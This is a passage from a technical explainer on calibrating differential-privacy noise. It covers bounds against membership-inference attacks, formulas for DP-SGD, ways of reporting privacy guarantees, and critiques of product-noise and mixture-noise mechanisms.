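In the third row, direct calibration needs 39% less noise. Calibrating through ε adds more noise than the target requires because it assumes the worst mechanism that satisfies ε = 1.6, and Gaussian noise protects privacy much better than that mechanism. The σ from direct calibration has an ε of about 2.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so a reader who looked only at ε would think it far less private than the developer intended.

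#### Noise saved and accuracy gained

DP-SGD has no such formula, because each record takes part in an unknown subset of the steps. Kulynych and colleagues start from the two privacy loss distributions that a numerical accountant computes, one with the record in the data and one without it. The best attack again applies a threshold, now to the privacy loss, so summing each distribution above the threshold gives the FPR and the TPR. One evaluation takes about half a second, and a binary search over the noise level takes about a minute.

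In a simulation of 10,000 steps, where each record had a 0.1% chance of entering each batch, calibrating to attack accuracy cut the noise by a factor of up to 3.5. Calibrating to the attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate cut it by a factor of up to 2.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 67,348 sentences from SST-2 at five noise levels. At the same limit on the TPR, direct calibration raised accuracy by up to 18.3 percentage points. Each setting had only one training run, but a gain this large is unlikely to be chance. Converting ε to attack risk overstates the risk of all five models, so a developer who relies on it has to pick a noisier one. The gain comes entirely from measuring the risk more precisely, so a developer who already computes the exact attack limits gains nothing.

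### What an accuracy limit leaves open

The second row of the table shows the danger of limiting only the attacker's accuracy. Both values of σ keep that accuracy at or below 75%, but with the smaller one the attacker can find 16.4% of the people whose records the developer used while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If each person is equally likely to be in the data or not, 94% of the people the attacker flags were in it, compared with 68% for the larger σ.

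Accuracy is an average over all the attacker's guesses, so many near-random guesses can hide a few confident ones. This problem can be worse for other mechanisms than for Gaussian noise. For example, a procedure that publishes a person's record with probability 5%, and otherwise releases nothing, gives the attacker an accuracy of only 52.5%, yet lets the attacker identify some people in the data without any false alarms. Kulynych and colleagues proved that, for some mechanisms, switching from the usual calibration to a 75% accuracy limit can raise the TPR by about 30 percentage points at an FPR of 10%. They therefore recommend fixing the TPR at a low FPR rather than limiting accuracy. For mechanisms that could publish a record outright, they advise keeping the usual calibration with δ far below 1/n.

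Limiting the TPR at one FPR does not remove the problem entirely. The noise in the third row allows a TPR of at most 5% at an FPR of 1%, or five times the FPR. At an FPR of 10⁻⁵, it allows a TPR of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, or 17 times the FPR. Such identifications are rare, but the attacker can be confident in them. Kulynych and colleagues leave open which rates a developer should choose and whether 5%, the usual threshold in the sciences, would satisfy data protection law.

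### A closed formula for DP-SGD

Most programs for training neural networks use every record once per epoch (one pass through the data) instead of drawing independent batches. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, studied a version that keeps this property. At the start of each epoch, every record goes to one of M steps at random. With E epochs and noise multiplier z, they proved that the accuracy of any membership inference attack on the final model is at most

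½ + ¼·√((1 + (e^(1/z²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

The proof reduces an epoch to M normal draws, one for each step. All the draws have mean 0 unless the record is in the training data, in which case one draw, at a step the attacker does not know, has mean 1/z. The ratio of the density with the record to the density without it is an average of M terms. When the record is absent, these terms are independent, each with mean 1 and variance e^(1/z²) − 1, so the ratio has variance (e^(1/z²) − 1)/M. One plus the total variance over all epochs is the product of one plus the variance for each epoch, and the attacker's advantage is at most half the square root of the total variance.

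For M = 100, E = 100 and z = 4, the limit is 56.5%. Solving for z gives a formula for the noise. If A is the tolerated advantage, at most ½,

z = 1/√(ln(1 + M((1 + 4A²)^(1/E) − 1))).

A limit of 55% on accuracy, or A = 0.1, requires z ≈ 5.10 with the same M and E. Ertan and van Dijk also compute the exact limit numerically, which takes seconds and requires 13% to 20% less noise than the formula in their main experiments. Image and text classifiers trained with the exact value were 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the formula, and their accuracy was within 0.06 points of that obtained with an existing accountant. One run of that accountant took between 6.5 minutes and 7.1 hours, and finding the right noise requires repeated runs.

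The best attack on a linear model came close to the exact limit, while attacks on ResNet-18, a deep network, did little better than guessing. The proof covers only training in which each record's gradient does not depend on the rest of the batch, which rules out batch normalisation. It also requires dividing by a public constant, so that the divisor does not leak information about the data.

The formula is convenient, but it limits only the attacker's accuracy, so it has the weakness described above. Taken alone, a bound of 0.1 on the advantage would allow an attacker to identify 10% of the members with no false alarms. This algorithm's actual limit is much stricter at low false positive rates, but a developer has to compute it separately.

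### Comparing and reporting guarantees

Targets based on attack success are hard to compare. Suppose one developer promises a TPR of at most 5% at an FPR of 1%, and another promises at most 20% at an FPR of 10%. The second promise protects people better, although it may look weaker, because with Gaussian noise it requires μ = 0.44, against 0.68 for the first. The rates also do not add up across releases. Two releases that each allow a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 1% together allow 8.7%, and finding this combined rate requires converting each one to μ and combining the μ values.

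*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) proposes that developers report the Gaussian DP parameter μ. In many practical cases, μ carries almost the same information as the full list of valid (ε, δ) pairs, and a regulator can derive any attack rate from it. Researchers who compare unusual mechanisms still need the full curve of TPR against FPR, because μ describes some of these mechanisms inaccurately.

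People who are used to ε need a way to convert it to μ. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, matched μ to an ε with δ = 0 by comparing how well the strongest attacker could do under each. They recommend μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious general rule, which means σ = 5Δ/ε. At ε = 1, this gives 34% more noise than exact calibration at δ = 10⁻⁵ and lowers δ to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. At ε = 10, it gives μ = 2 and almost the same noise as exact calibration. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* objects that μ is on a different scale from the familiar ε, and proposes converting each guarantee to a single equivalent ε.

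Official guidance is more general. The US standards agency NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues) in March 2025, after a draft in December 2023. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, NIST advises organisations to choose ε and δ based on the sensitivity of the data and the purpose of the release, and to document their choice and reasons.

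*We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of privacy label design, found nine kinds of information that experts considered essential. They include ε and δ, the unit of privacy (a single record or everything from one person), the mechanism and its settings, the accuracy of the result, and how well real attacks perform. Eight of the experts singled out ε, and three stressed δ.

For the running example, a useful report would state that the privacy unit is one image, that neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one image, and that Δ = 0.004 and σ = 0.0149. Readers can then work out that μ = 0.268, ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the TPR is at most 2% at an FPR of 1%.

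### Product noise

All these methods keep the noise Gaussian and change only its size, but another line of work changes its shape. Gaussian noise in d dimensions is a random direction multiplied by a random length, and the length is close to σ√d. In *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) keep the random direction but draw the length as s·|N|, where N is a single standard normal number, and call the result product noise.

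The scale s still has to grow with d, and their theorem sets it to

s² = (2Δ²/ε²) · k^(4/d) · (d/4 + 3/2)^(1 + 4/d) / e^(1 + 2/d),

where k is a constant that lowers δ as it rises. For large d this is close to dΔ²/(2eε²), where e is 2.718. The classical formula gives Gaussian noise a mean squared length of 2d ln(1.25/δ)Δ²/ε², which is about 127 times as much at δ = 10⁻⁵. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that, at this δ, product noise is shorter than classical Gaussian noise whenever d is at least 14. This rule does not use exact calibration. At ε = 0.1 and d = 14, exactly calibrated Gaussian noise has a slightly smaller mean squared length than product noise.

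They tested it with output perturbation of logistic regression. The table gives test accuracy in percent at a stated ε of 0.01.

| Dataset | Features | Product noise | Classical Gaussian | Exact Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 104 | 83.94 | 63.92 | 70.13 |
| KDDCup99 | 114 | 86.80 | 83.60 | 86.34 |
| Synthetic-H | 20,000 | 93.30 | 54.17 | 62.36 |
| Real-sim | 20,958 | 92.70 | 55.18 | 76.80 |

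On RCV1, a collection of news texts with 47,236 features, product noise reached 74.46% at ε ≈ 0.003, while exact Gaussian noise reached 70.80% at an ε ten times as large.

#### Why the accuracies are not comparable

The dimension and the stated ε are the same in each row, but δ differs. The Gaussian methods used δ = 1/n², which is below 10⁻⁹ on these datasets. For product noise, the theorem gives a δ between about 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ at the tested value of k = 1,000. On Adult, this δ is about five times 1/n.

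The privacy proof also contains an error that matters much more. It calculates the density of the noise at a point by multiplying the density of its length by the density of its direction, but omits the required division by r^(d−1), where r is the point's distance from the centre. This division is needed because points at distance r lie on a sphere whose area grows as r^(d−1). With d = 784, if a point is 0.1% farther from one candidate than from the other, this factor alone makes the densities under the two candidates differ by a ratio of about 1.001⁷⁸³ ≈ 2.2.

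In the running example, with ε = 1 and k = 100,000, the theorem gives s ≈ 0.050, so the noise is typically less than an eighth as long as exact Gaussian noise, whose length is 0.42. Along the line between two candidate weight vectors, its standard deviation is only 0.050/√784 ≈ 0.0018, while the vectors can be 0.004 apart. An attacker who picks the candidate nearer to the release is wrong only when the noise pushes the release more than 0.002 towards the other candidate, which happens about 9% of the time. The attacker is therefore right about 91% of the time, although ε = 1 allows at most 73%.

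The higher accuracies therefore come at least partly from weaker privacy and do not show that product noise is better than Gaussian noise. Liu, Ji and colleagues also report smaller values of ε for DP-SGD with product noise, but those values depend on the same theorem.

### Optimal noise for a single number

Researchers know much more about the best noise distribution for a single released number. In 2025 Selvi and colleagues searched numerically for the distributions with the smallest expected error at a given ε and δ. The best densities had several peaks spaced Δ apart, each lower than the one before it by a factor of about e^ε. When a changed record shifts the true value by Δ, the peaks still line up, and the two densities differ by about the permitted factor.

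Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann built a simpler version of this shape from normal curves in *Mind the Gap*. Their noise has a density proportional to

Σ e^(−|k|ε) · exp(−(x − kΔ)²/(2σ²)),

where k runs over the whole numbers from −K to K. A program then finds a small σ that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. With K = 0 this is ordinary Gaussian noise.

These comparisons all concern the release of a single number, with the same ε, δ and Δ for every method. The mixture had a smaller average absolute error than exactly calibrated Gaussian noise in 142 of 150 settings. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the reduction was 68% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 10, but there was none at ε = 0.1. Compared with the best of five non-Gaussian designs, the mixture's error was about 2.5 times as large at ε = 0.1, but 4% smaller at ε = 1 and 93% smaller at ε = 10. Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann write that their noise beats these rivals for ε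 of 1 or more, but in their own results at δ = 10⁻⁶, the mixture's error was 37% larger than the best rival's at ε = 1 and 27% larger at ε = 2.

Mechanisms with the same ε and δ can still give different protection. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, exact Gaussian noise has an average absolute error of 0.40Δ and limits an attacker who starts from even odds to 84% accuracy. The mixture's average error is 0.0067Δ, so its error can exceed Δ/2 in at most 1.4% of releases. An attacker who picks the nearer of two candidates Δ apart is therefore right at least 98.6% of the time. The definition permits this because ε = 10 allows up to 99.995% accuracy. Most of the reduction in error at large ε comes from giving up protection that Gaussian noise provides beyond its stated guarantee.

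The same tradeoff appears when a developer releases several numbers. Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann prove that their noise satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), the same formula as for Gaussian noise. The mixture's σ is the width of one peak, which is below 0.009Δ at ε = 10, so the formula gives a ρ above 7,000, compared with 2 for exact Gaussian noise. If a developer instead fixes ρ, both kinds of noise need the same σ, and the extra peaks only make the mixture noisier.

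The mixture works only for single numbers, not for vectors such as trained weights, because a changed record can move a vector in any direction and the peaks would no longer line up. Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann leave the extension to vectors for future work. They also cite Rinberg and colleagues, who found that generalised Gaussian noise, a family of distributions with one peak and adjustable tails, does not improve on normal noise.
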